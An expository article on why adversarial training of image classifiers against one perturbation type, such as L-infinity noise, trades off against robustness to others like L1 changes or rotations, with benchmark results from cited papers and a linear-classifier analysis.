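# Why robustness to one perturbation type can trade off against another

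## Perturbation types, budgets and robust accuracy

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a label such as "truck" or "frog" to a picture. Classifiers that do well on ordinary pictures often fail on adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly and deliberately so that a person still sees a truck but the classifier outputs another label. A classifier is robust if it keeps the right label under such alterations. Robustness is always defined for a particular kind of alteration, and training a classifier to withstand one kind often leaves it weak against another, or even weaker than before.

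CIFAR-10 is a standard research collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Each picture measures 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). Three attackers might each try to make a classifier mislabel a photograph of a truck from this collection. The first may change all 3,072 numbers, but each by no more than 8/255, about 3% of the full range, which makes the photograph look faintly grainy. The second may change any numbers by any amount as long as the changes add up to no more than 12, which is enough to turn four black pixels white. The third may rotate the picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to 3 pixels in each direction. The first two attackers' limits are common ones in Croce and Hein's *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*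 (2022), and the third's come from Engstrom, Tran and colleagues' *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017).

### Norms and budgets

The changes that an attacker may make to an input form a perturbation set, and the budget, written ε, is the size limit of that set. For changes to pixel values, a norm measures the size. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes. The L2 norm is their Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of their squares. The L-infinity norm is the largest single change. All changes δ whose norm stays within the budget make up a norm ball of radius ε:

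$$B_p(\epsilon) = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon\}$$

The same change can have different sizes under different norms, as a row of four grey pixels with the values (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4) illustrates.

| Change | Difference in each pixel | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise on every pixel | +0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| One pixel made brighter | 0, 0, 0, +0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
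| Row shifted right by one pixel, gap filled with black | −0.2, −0.3, −0.4, +0.5 | 1.4 | 0.73 | 0.5 |

Suppose the L-infinity budget is 0.1 and the L1 budget is 0.3. The noise lies inside the L-infinity ball but outside the L1 ball, while the single bright pixel lies inside the L1 ball but outside the L-infinity ball. The shift lies far outside both, although a viewer sees only that the pattern has moved. Engstrom and colleagues point out that pictures close in some norm look alike, but that pictures can also look alike when they are far apart in every norm. Rotations and translations therefore need their own perturbation set, with a budget in degrees and pixels.

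Budgets are conventions. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, choose the perturbation set to capture perceptual similarity, but no formula determines where that similarity ends. For CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein use 8/255 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1, while Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, use 4/255 for L-infinity and 2000/255, about 7.8, for L1. On MNIST, whose images of handwritten digits are mostly black background, Tramèr and Boneh's L-infinity budget is much larger (0.3), and they use 2 for L2 and 10 for L1. Robust accuracies measured under different budgets are therefore not directly comparable.

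### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

The usual defence is adversarial training, which Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, still count among the most effective. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights θ to make its loss L, a measure of how wrong its output is, small on the training pictures. In adversarial training the loss has to be small on the worst altered version of each picture. Mądry and colleagues write this as a min-max problem over pictures x with labels y:

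$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) \Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches the perturbation set S for the change that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training. For norm balls, the standard way to approximate the inner problem is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss:

1. Start from the original picture or from a random point in the norm ball around it.
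2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction and the rate at which each pixel value affects the loss.
3. Take a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest for a step of that size, with size measured in the chosen norm.
4. If the total change now exceeds the budget, move it back to the nearest point in the ball. For L-infinity this means clipping each pixel's change to the range from −ε to ε.
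5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, then update the network's weights on the altered picture.

The norm matters in the third step, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) illustrates geometrically. Suppose the gradient for the four grey pixels is (0.8, −0.3, 0.1, −0.5) and the step size is 0.05. The L-infinity step uses only the signs and moves every pixel by the full amount, giving (+0.05, −0.05, +0.05, −0.05). The L2 step scales the gradient to length 0.05, giving roughly (+0.040, −0.015, +0.005, −0.025). The L1 step changes only the most sensitive pixel, giving (+0.05, 0, 0, 0). L-infinity training therefore exposes a network to dense, faint noise, and L1 training to sparse, strong changes. Changing one value at a time is very slow in a real picture with thousands of values, so Tramèr and Boneh designed an L1 attack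 that updates all pixels whose gradients exceed a chosen percentile.

Rotations and translations need a different search method. The attack has only three parameters (one angle and two shifts), but Engstrom and colleagues found that the loss over these parameters has many local peaks where gradient steps get stuck. They instead tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts.

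PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst change in the ball, and the evidence for it is experimental. When Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual pictures, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. PGD can still miss a harmful change and make a model look more robust than it is, so robust accuracy measured with PGD is an upper bound on the true value.

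### Robust, average and union accuracy

The robust accuracy of a classifier f against one perturbation set S is the share of test pictures that it labels correctly under every change in the set:

$$\text{RA}(f; S) = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\, f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for all } \delta \in S \,\big]$$

For rotations, x + δ stands for the rotated picture. In practice researchers test the worst change that their attacks can find. With several perturbation sets S₁ to Sₙ there are two ways to combine the results. Average robust accuracy is the mean of the separate figures, and union accuracy is the share of pictures that survive all the sets:

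$$\text{Average} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{RA}(f; S_i), \qquad \text{Union} = \text{RA}(f; S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_n)$$

Ten imaginary test pictures show how far these can diverge. Suppose the L-infinity attacker fools the classifier on pictures 8, 9 and 10, so that robust accuracy against L-infinity is 70%. The L1 attacker also fools it on three pictures. If those are again 8, 9 and 10, seven pictures survive both attackers and union accuracy is 70%. If they are 5, 6 and 7, only pictures 1 to 4 survive both and union accuracy is 40%. An overlap of two pictures gives 60% and an overlap of one gives 50%. Average robust accuracy is 70% throughout. In general, for two perturbation sets,

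$$\text{RA}_1 + \text{RA}_2 - 1 \;\le\; \text{Union} \;\le\; \min(\text{RA}_1, \text{RA}_2)$$

with zero as the floor if the left side is negative.

Average and union accuracy also differ in real models. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network trained only against L-infinity perturbations. Its accuracy was 48.1% against L-infinity, 59.8% against L2 and 7.7% against L1. The average was therefore 38.5%, while the union accuracy was 7.7%. Union accuracy can also fall below the worst single result, because different attacks can succeed on different pictures. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports an L-infinity-trained model with an average accuracy of 61.67% over twelve attacks. Its lowest accuracy against any single attack is 30.75%, but it classifies only 13.2% of pictures correctly under all twelve.

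Tramèr and Boneh think average accuracy shows the trade-off between perturbation types most clearly, but they consider union accuracy the better measure of security because a real attacker can pick whichever type works on a given image. Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, also use union accuracy as their main measure. The union attacker can apply either L-infinity noise or L1 changes to an image, each up to its own budget, but can't combine them.

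Each measure has a corresponding way to train against several types at once. To raise the average, one trains on the altered pictures from all the attacks. To raise the union, one trains only on the altered version of each picture that causes the highest loss. According to Jiang and Singh, averaging generally preserves accuracy on unaltered pictures but gives lower union accuracy, since it puts no special penalty on the worst case.

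### The no-trade-off benchmark

A model's loss of robustness is usually measured against specialist models, each adversarially trained against a single perturbation set. If there were no trade-off, one model could match each specialist's robust accuracy on the set that specialist was trained against. If the specialists' robust accuracies are A₁ to Aₙ, that model's average robust accuracy would be their mean. Its union accuracy could be as high as the smallest of them if its failures on the different sets overlapped as much as possible.

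On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh's model trained only against L-infinity perturbations reached 71.0% robust accuracy against that type, and their model trained only against L1 perturbations reached 66.2% against L1. The benchmark for a jointly trained model is therefore 68.6% for the average and 66.2% for the union. Their best jointly trained model reached only 64.1% for the average and 61.1% for the union.

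The shortfall in average accuracy is stronger evidence of a trade-off than the shortfall in union accuracy, because it shows that the model does worse than at least one specialist. A model that matched both specialists could still have a union accuracy as low as 37.2% if it failed on different pictures under each attack, so a low union accuracy alone is not enough to show a trade-off. In this case the average and union accuracies are close, and Tramèr and Boneh infer that the model classifies most pictures correctly under either both attacks or neither.

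A specialist model's robust accuracy is not an upper limit for its perturbation type. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, blended the weights of models with different kinds of robustness, and some blends withstood L2 attacks better than the model they had fine-tuned for L2 alone. The benchmark for each perturbation type therefore changes whenever someone trains a better specialist.

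In the most severe trade-off, two perturbation sets are mutually exclusive, meaning that no classifier does better than guessing on average over both. Tramèr and Boneh proved that such pairs exist for simple artificial data. On real images the conflict is milder and can be one-sided. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), which covers 21 attacks, brief extra training against norm-bounded noise improved robustness to most "semantic" attacks, which resemble natural image corruptions. Extra training against most of the semantic attacks tended to reduce robustness to norm-bounded noise.

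An ensemble of two networks, one robust to L-infinity noise and the other to L1 changes, may be robust to neither, as Tramèr and Boneh warn. Under an L-infinity attack, the first network labels the image correctly but the second may not, and the reverse may happen under an L1 attack. When the networks disagree, nothing indicates which one is right. If the system averages their confidence, the attacker can look for a change that makes the wrong network very confident.

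A detector that recognises the attack and passes the picture to the right specialist would solve the problem, but the defence would then depend entirely on the detector, a weakness that Jiang and Singh see in ensemble defences generally. Tramèr and Boneh give one case where detection is easy. Their rotation attack on CIFAR-10 leaves black pixels along the edges, so a system could send pictures with black edges to the rotation specialist and all others to the L-infinity specialist. This would achieve the benchmark average but not necessarily the benchmark union, since the two specialists may fail on different pictures.

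Averaging the weights of specialist models can give some robustness to L1, L2 and L-infinity perturbations together, provided the models' weights correspond to one another. Croce and colleagues kept this correspondence by starting from a single robust network and fine-tuning copies of it against other norms. Their best weighted average had a union accuracy of 42.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.2% for a model trained on all three attacks at once.

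### Three explanations for the shortfall

One explanation is that the conflict comes from the data. The features of a picture that survive L-infinity noise may differ from those that survive L1 changes, in which case no classifier can rely on both. Another is that the conflict comes from the budgets, since it depends on how far each perturbation set extends beyond the others. Croce and Hein note that if one norm ball contained the rest, robustness to that ball alone would be enough. The remaining explanation is that the models or their training are inadequate. Maini and colleagues argue that simple ways of combining attacks produce poor compromises, and Mądry and colleagues found that robust classification needs much larger networks than ordinary classification. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026), more training pictures reduced the error under attacks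 in several norms.

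## How much robustness models lose when trained against several norms

Each of the three explanations has to account for measurements of how well a specialist model does under norms left out of its training, and of how far a single model trained against several norms falls short of the specialists.

### Specialists under other norms

The first warnings concerned a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on MNIST digits to resist L-infinity noise. Sharma and Chen attacked it in 2017 with changes based on the L1 norm, and Schott and colleagues later built models that resisted either L-infinity or L2 changes well, but not both. Tramèr and Boneh, who review this work, add that Mądry's network did no better than an undefended one against L1 and L2 attacks, and sometimes did worse.

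The same pattern appears on CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, against one norm at a time and then attacked it under all three norms, with budgets of 8/255 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. The figures are percentages, averaged over three training runs.

| Trained against | Unaltered pictures | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
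| L-infinity | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| L2 | 88.9 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 | 20.9 |
| L1 | 85.9 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 22.1 |

The 7.7% under L1 given earlier is for a single L-infinity specialist that Croce and Hein used for fine-tuning. All three specialists are fairly robust under L2, but little robustness carries over between L-infinity and L1. Croce and Hein find this reasonable because L-infinity and L1 attacks produce very different changes, with L2 in between. The L1 specialist keeps 22.1% under L-infinity, nearly three times what the L-infinity specialist keeps under L1.

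A model that is more robust under one norm is not necessarily more robust under others. One of the strongest L-infinity models that Croce and Hein tested, a much larger network trained with extra pictures, reached 65.6% accuracy under L-infinity but only 8.1% under L1. They then fine-tuned it against L1 for only three epochs (passes through the training pictures). Its L1 accuracy rose to 70.2%, but its L-infinity accuracy fell by about half, to 33.9%.

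On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, Croce and Hein compared two models from the same research group that were trained only against L-infinity perturbations. One was a ResNet-50 and the other a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. Their accuracies under L-infinity attacks were almost equal, at 36.7% and 35.6%, but under L2 attacks the ResNet-50 reached only 15.6% and the transformer 40.1%. Under L1 attacks both did very poorly, at 0.0% and 3.1%. Robustness to one norm therefore does not determine robustness to another, even on the same data, and the architecture or the training recipe must account for some of the difference.

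### Transfer across a range of budgets

All these results come from a single budget per norm, and a different choice could make transfer look better or worse. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) varied the budgets as well. They used 100 ImageNet classes and five types of attack: L-infinity, L2, L1, a JPEG attack that alters the coefficients stored in the JPEG format, and an elastic attack that bends the picture by shifting its pixels along a smooth field. Six or seven budgets per type gave 32 attacks. They trained ResNet-50 networks against each type over its range of budgets, then measured every network's accuracy under all 32 attacks.

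An elastic shift of four pixels and a brightness change of 8/255 have no common scale, so Kang and colleagues chose the smallest and largest budgets for each attack by their effect. At the smallest budget, an adversarially trained network should be about as accurate as an ordinary network on unaltered pictures. At the largest, the attack should either sharply reduce accuracy despite adversarial training or confuse people. When they deliberately cut the ranges unevenly, the L1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than they did in the full grid.

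They drew only conclusions that hold however one matches the scales. Training against elastic attacks with a budget of 4 or more generally raised accuracy against large elastic distortions but lowered it against every other type, which is a trade-off and not just a failure to transfer. Compared with L-infinity training, L2 training gave slightly lower accuracy under L-infinity attacks and higher accuracy under all the others.

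*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up by the same group, measures these effects. It scores a model against an attack by adding up the model's accuracies at six budgets, dividing by the sum of the best accuracies that adversarial training against that attack achieves, and multiplying by 100. A score of 100 means the model does as well as models trained specifically against that attack. The last column below averages the scores for six attacks that none of these models were trained against: L1, elastic, JPEG, and simulated fog, snow and patterned noise. Budgets are on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

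| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures (%) | L-infinity score | L2 score | Mean score, six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, budget 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, budget 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, budget 2400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L-infinity 8 and L2 2400 jointly | 76.5 | 80.0 | 87.3 | 50.8 |

Raising the L-infinity training budget from 4 to 32 added 16 points to the L-infinity score and took almost 32 points off the L2 score. Part of the L2 loss came from a 13-point fall in accuracy on unaltered pictures, because a picture that the network gets wrong without any attack counts as a failure under every attack. But the L-infinity score rose despite that fall, so the network also traded L2 robustness for L-infinity robustness. It still withstood L2 attacks much better than an ordinary network.

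Joint training against L-infinity and L2 gave almost the same robustness as L2 training alone, but took twice the computation. Joint training against L-infinity and L1 did worse than L1 training at the same budget, especially at large budgets. Joint training against L-infinity and elastic attacks never matched the elastic score of a model trained only against moderate elastic attacks. An explanation of the trade-off therefore has to account for why some pairs of perturbation types conflict much more than others.

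### The CIFAR-10 experiment with L1 and L-infinity

Tramèr and Boneh measured the loss for one of the difficult pairs. Their budgets were 4/255 for L-infinity and 2000/255 for L1, and every model was the same wide ResNet, a network with more channels per layer than a standard one. They trained one specialist for each norm and two joint models, one aimed at union accuracy (the max strategy) and one at average accuracy (the avg strategy). If A₁ to Aₙ are the attacks, and Aₖ(x) is the altered picture that attack k produces, the two strategies are

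$$\text{max:}\quad \min_\theta \sum_i \max_{k}\, L\big(f_\theta(A_k(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

$$\text{avg:}\quad \min_\theta \sum_i \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(A_k(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

Suppose the L-infinity version of a truck picture causes a loss of 0.9 and the L1 version a loss of 1.3. The max strategy updates the network on the L1 version alone. The avg strategy updates it on both, using their average loss of 1.1. Both strategies run every attack on every picture, so the computation they require grows in proportion to the number of perturbation types.

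Tramèr and Boneh tested on 1,000 images. They attacked each one with PGD for L-infinity and with three methods for L1, one of which needs no gradients. They counted an image as robust to L1 only if all three L1 attacks failed. The results, in per cent, were as follows.

| Training | Unaltered pictures | L-infinity | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity only | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
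| L1 only | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Both, avg strategy | 91.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Both, max strategy | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

The max model's union accuracy is 5.1 points below the no-trade-off benchmark, a small gap compared with the L-infinity specialist's collapse under L1. Joint training helps a great deal. The better specialist, trained on L1, has a union accuracy of 53.1%, and the max strategy covers 8.0 of the 13.1 points between that and the benchmark. The gap looks larger when measured in errors, since the max model fails on 38.9% of pictures, about 15% more than the benchmark's 33.8%.

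Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. With 1,000 test pictures, the sampling error of each percentage is about 1.5 points, and the joint models do worse than the specialists under both norms. Tramèr and Boneh found a similar gap, usually 5 to 10 percentage points of additional error, in their other experiments, including those with rotations. On MNIST, joint training against three norms did far worse, partly because of gradient masking.

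The joint models' accuracy on unaltered pictures lies between that of the two specialists, so their broader robustness did not come at the expense of ordinary accuracy. They also reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures, which shows that they could fit both attacks on pictures they had seen, but their robustness fell short on new ones. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised more because they failed to find features robust to both attacks. Too few training pictures could have the same effect, so it is unclear from this result alone whether the cause is a conflict in the data or a lack of data.

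### Splitting the union error

Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, use an identity to separate weakness under one norm from the effect of attacks succeeding on different pictures. Call the norm under which the model makes more errors r, and the other norm q. Then

$$R_{\text{union}} = R_r + R_{\text{align}}$$

where R_r is the share of pictures on which the r attack succeeds, and R_align, the alignment error, is the share of pictures that withstand the r attack but not the q attack. The identity holds because every picture in the union error either falls to r, and is in the first term, or survives r and falls to q, and is in the second. Applied to Tramèr and Boneh's four adversarially trained models, it gives these percentages:

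| Training | Harder norm | Error under harder norm | Alignment error | Union error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | L1 | 83.6 | 0.0 | 83.6 |
| L1 only | L-infinity | 46.6 | 0.3 | 46.9 |
| Both, avg strategy | L1 | 39.2 | 1.4 | 40.6 |
| Both, max strategy | L1 | 37.5 | 1.4 | 38.9 |

The alignment error is small in every model, and smallest in the L-infinity specialist, which has by far the worst union accuracy. A small alignment error therefore doesn't indicate broad robustness. The max model's 5.1-point gap consists of 3.7 points of robustness lost under L1 itself (62.5%, compared with the specialist's 66.2%) and 1.4 points of alignment error. Jiang and colleagues design their training to reduce the alignment error, but removing it entirely from this model without changing the L1 accuracy would recover only slightly more than a quarter of the gap.

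Average and union accuracy nearly coincide because most pictures withstand either both attacks or neither. Under the max strategy, 61.1% withstand both, 32.9% withstand neither, 4.6% withstand only L-infinity and 1.4% only L1. Pictures that withstand only one attack count half toward the average and not at all toward the union, so the average is 3.0 points higher, at 64.1% against 61.1%. If the two attacks succeeded independently, union accuracy would be about 41%. Some pictures are evidently easier to classify robustly whichever attack one uses, as Tramèr and Boneh also suggest.

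Jiang and colleagues treat a larger union error as a more severe trade-off. But union error also rises when the images are hard to classify or the perturbation budgets are large, and it can miss losses under the easier norms, as Croce and Hein's ResNet-18 experiment shows. They also trained the network against all three norms at once, using Tramèr and Boneh's two strategies. The table compares the results, in per cent, with those of the best specialist for each norm.

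| Model | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists (benchmark) | 48.1 | 68.7 | 59.5 | 58.8 | 48.1 |
| Max strategy | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 53.4 | 44.0 |
| Avg strategy | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 53.8 | 40.1 |

The max model's union accuracy is 4.1 points below the benchmark. Its L1 accuracy is 10.9 points below, but most of that loss does not affect union accuracy, because L-infinity remains the harder norm and most images misclassified under L1 attacks are also misclassified under L-infinity attacks. The avg model loses more than 7 points under each of L-infinity and L1 and almost none under L2. Both strategies lower average accuracy by about 5 points, and the choice between them largely determines which norms lose the most.

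In 2022, Croce and Hein raised the best reported union accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 51.2% by fine-tuning the large L-infinity network described above against L1 and L-infinity. Its accuracy rose from 8.1% to 58.3% under L1 and fell from 65.6% to 54.3% under L-infinity. Both figures are more than 11 points below what the same architecture achieves as a specialist, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because the joint model was fine-tuned for only three epochs. In 2026, Jin and colleagues reported a new state of the art in union accuracy for a ResNet-18 at two sets of budgets, one with 2/255 for L-infinity and the other with 1.5 for L2. Neither set matches Croce and Hein's, so we can't tell from the newer results how far the older gap has closed.

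### Benchmarks with many attacks

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) covers a wider range of attacks than experiments with two or three norms. It compares 16 CIFAR-10 models under nine attack types, each at 20 strengths. The types include the three norms, colour shifts, elastic distortions and small displacements of pixels. For each of the 180 attacks, it expresses the model's accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained against that attack.

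The best average score over all attacks was 67.76, for a model trained against all three norms with additional pictures. A model trained against L2 alone, with a million synthetic pictures, came second with 65.44, ahead of the winning method without additional pictures (63.54). This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that L2 training transfers well. The scores for each model's worst attack were far lower. The highest was 3.30, which means at most 3.3% accuracy, so every model did worse under some attack than random guessing among ten classes would.

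These low scores do not measure a trade-off directly. None of the 16 models had trained against all nine types, so an unknown part of the shortfall comes from unfamiliar attacks. The comparison with a ResNet-18 also favours entries that use larger networks. A separate experiment by Dai and colleagues comes closer to showing a conflict. They trained networks against changes limited by a learned measure of visual similarity, and found that longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score. The elastic attack caused this drop, while the worst score improved for every other type. Kang and colleagues had seen the reverse effect, with elastic training reducing robustness to the other types.

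Training against several norms can also help with attacks outside the training set. Croce and Hein tested larger CIFAR-10 networks against eight unseen attacks, including small patches, altered picture frames, fog and elastic distortion. The best model trained against a single norm classified 8.6% of pictures correctly under all eight, compared with 15.3% for the model trained with the max strategy. Both figures are low, but the joint model gained some broader robustness in exchange for its losses on the individual norms.

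In *Adversarial Frontiers*, a more recent benchmark, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) question comparisons of models at a fixed budget. For each picture, they look for the smallest change that fools a model under each of the L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity norms, where L0 counts the altered values. A model's robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of pictures whose smallest change exceeds ε, and plotting it for every ε gives a curve. The curves of different models can cross, so the ranking can depend on the budget. Moving away from the usual L2 budget on CIFAR-10 shifted 17 defences by at least five places. On ImageNet, all ten models shifted by at least two places under L-infinity. The alternative ranking in the paper is based on how far a model's curve lies below the best accuracy that any model achieves at each budget.

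Tramèr and Boneh's 5.1-point gap between joint and specialist models is also specific to one pair of perturbation budgets, and the gap could be larger or smaller at another. Measured robustness also depends on the strength of the attacks. With enough computation, Scionis and colleagues' combinations of L1 attacks matched or outperformed AutoAttack, the standard test suite, on all 13 defences they held out for testing, so some published L1 accuracies may be too high.

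## Why linear classifiers trade L1 margin against L-infinity margin

Linear classifiers offer the simplest case for the view that the conflict lies in the data, because their robustness is easy to calculate exactly. A linear classifier for two classes multiplies each input value by a fixed weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and outputs one class if this score is positive and the other if it is negative. In symbols, it computes sign(w·x + b), where x is the input and w is the list of weights. The boundary between the classes is the set of inputs with a score of zero. An input's margin in a given norm is its distance to the boundary in that norm, and a correctly classified input stays correctly classified under every change smaller than its margin.

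### The distance to the boundary

To reach the boundary, a change δ has to cancel the score, so w·δ must equal −(w·x + b). Hölder's inequality limits what a change of a given size can do:

$$|w\cdot\delta| \le \|w\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1$$

The Lq norm is called the dual of the Lp norm. L1 and L-infinity are each other's duals, and L2 is its own. For every p, some change attains the limit exactly, so the distance to the boundary is

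$$d_p(x) = \frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_q}$$

*Generalizing, Decoding, and Optimizing Support Vector Machine Classification* (2018) credits this use of the dual norm to a 1999 paper by Mangasarian.

An L-infinity attacker shifts every input value by the full ε, which changes the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. An L1 attacker shifts only the value with the largest absolute weight, which changes the score by ε times that absolute weight. With weights (3, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, the L-infinity attacker changes the score by 0.45 and the L1 attacker by 0.3.

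L-infinity robustness therefore needs a small sum of absolute weights relative to the score, which favours putting all the weight on the few features that contribute most to the score. L1 robustness needs the largest absolute weight to be small relative to the score. This favours using every informative feature equally, since adding one doesn't reduce the L1 margin as long as its absolute weight doesn't exceed the largest.

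### One strong feature and 400 weak ones

Suppose the inputs of one class centre on a point μ and those of the other class on −μ. The class mean μ is 1 on one strong feature and 0.1 on each of 400 weak features. Set b to zero, give the strong feature a weight of 1, and give each weak feature a weight a between 0 and 1. At the class mean the score is 1 + 40a, so the margins are

$$d_1 = 1+40a, \qquad d_\infty = \frac{1+40a}{1+400a}$$

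| Weight on each weak feature | L-infinity margin | L2 margin | L1 margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strong feature only) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.28 | 1.37 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 (weights proportional to μ) | 0.12 | 2.24 | 5.0 |
| 1 (equal weights) | 0.10 | 2.05 | 41.0 |

Giving each weak feature a weight of only 0.01 raises the L1 margin by 40% and lowers the L-infinity margin by 72%. No other linear weighting avoids this trade-off, because for any L1 margin between 1 and 41, equal weights on the weak features can achieve the largest possible L-infinity margin. An L-infinity change of 0.1 cancels all 400 weak features, while an L1 attacker needs a total change of 40 to do the same. Either attacker needs a change of 1 to cancel the strong feature.

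Real inputs vary around their class mean. If every feature also has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, a classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 84.1% of unaltered inputs right, and one that weights all features equally gets 98.0% right. L-infinity changes of up to 0.1 lower these accuracies to 81.6% and 51.8%, respectively. L1 changes of up to 1 instead lower them to 50.0% and 97.7%, so each classifier is close to chance under one of the two attacks.

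For data of this kind, *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) derives the best linear classifier against L-infinity attacks. Its weights are the entries of the class mean, each moved towards zero by ε, with entries smaller than ε set to zero. When ε is 0.05, the strong feature has a weight of 0.95 and each weak feature has a weight of 0.05. When ε is 0.1, the weak features drop out, so no linear classifier can beat 81.6% at that ε. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) likewise finds that L-infinity robustness favours sparse weights in linear models, whereas dense weights can be nearly optimal for L2.

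### Class means without a conflict

How much the two margins conflict depends on how unequal the entries of μ are. At the class mean, the largest L-infinity margin a linear classifier can have is the largest absolute entry of μ. The largest L1 margin is the sum of the absolute entries, and weights of equal size on all informative features achieve it. Those same weights have an L-infinity margin equal to the average absolute entry over the informative features. Maximising L1 robustness therefore reduces L-infinity robustness only slightly when these features are about equally strong.

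Suppose the strong feature's mean is 0.12 instead of 1. Equal weights then reach the maximum L1 margin of 40.12 and an L-infinity margin of 0.10, compared with a maximum of 0.12. If all 401 features have a mean of 0.1, equal weights maximise both margins. If only one feature carries any information, using that feature alone maximises both. The conflict between the margins is severe when a few strong features coexist with many weak ones that are jointly informative.

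### Robust training as a penalty on the weights

The link between attacks and dual norms appeared in work on support vector machines (SVMs) well before research on deep networks. A linear SVM minimises the hinge loss, max(1 − y(w·x + b), 0), where the label y is +1 or −1. The loss is zero when an example is on the correct side of the decision boundary and its score, w·x + b, has magnitude at least 1. In practice, the SVM also minimises a regularisation penalty on the size of the weights, usually to prevent overfitting.

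Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that this penalty is equivalent to training against an attacker. If no linear classifier separates the training examples perfectly, then for any weights

$$\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|_p\le c}\ \sum_i \max\big(1-y_i(w\cdot(x_i+\delta_i)+b),\,0\big) \;=\; c\,\|w\|_q+\sum_i \max\big(1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b),\,0\big)$$

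An attacker's change δᵢ raises the hinge loss of its example by at most ‖w‖_q times the size of δᵢ, so the whole budget c raises the total loss by at most c‖w‖_q. The attacker reaches this bound by using the entire budget on one misclassified example, whose loss grows in direct proportion to the change in its score. Such an example always exists because the data are not separable.

In this theorem all the training examples share one budget. Adversarial training instead gives each example its own, which Xu and colleagues consider overly conservative because the total disturbance can then grow with the number of examples. The dual norm appears in that case too, but inside each example's loss. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, write the loss of a linear model under L-infinity attacks as

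$$\sum_i \ln\!\big(1+e^{-y_i\,w\cdot x_i+\epsilon\|w\|_1}\big)$$

Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, drew out what the equivalence implies for different attackers. A spammer who wants to change as few words as possible resembles an L1 attacker, so the best penalty is on the largest weight, and the resulting weights tend to be equal in size. Against an L-infinity attacker the best penalty is the L1 norm, which sets many weights to zero. They measure the evenness of d weights as

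$$E=\frac{\|w\|_1}{d\,\|w\|_\infty}$$

which ranges from 1/d for a single non-zero weight to 1 for equal weights. By the distance formula, dE is also the ratio of any input's L1 margin to its L-infinity margin. In the example with 401 features, this ratio rises from 1 to 401 as the weights become even.

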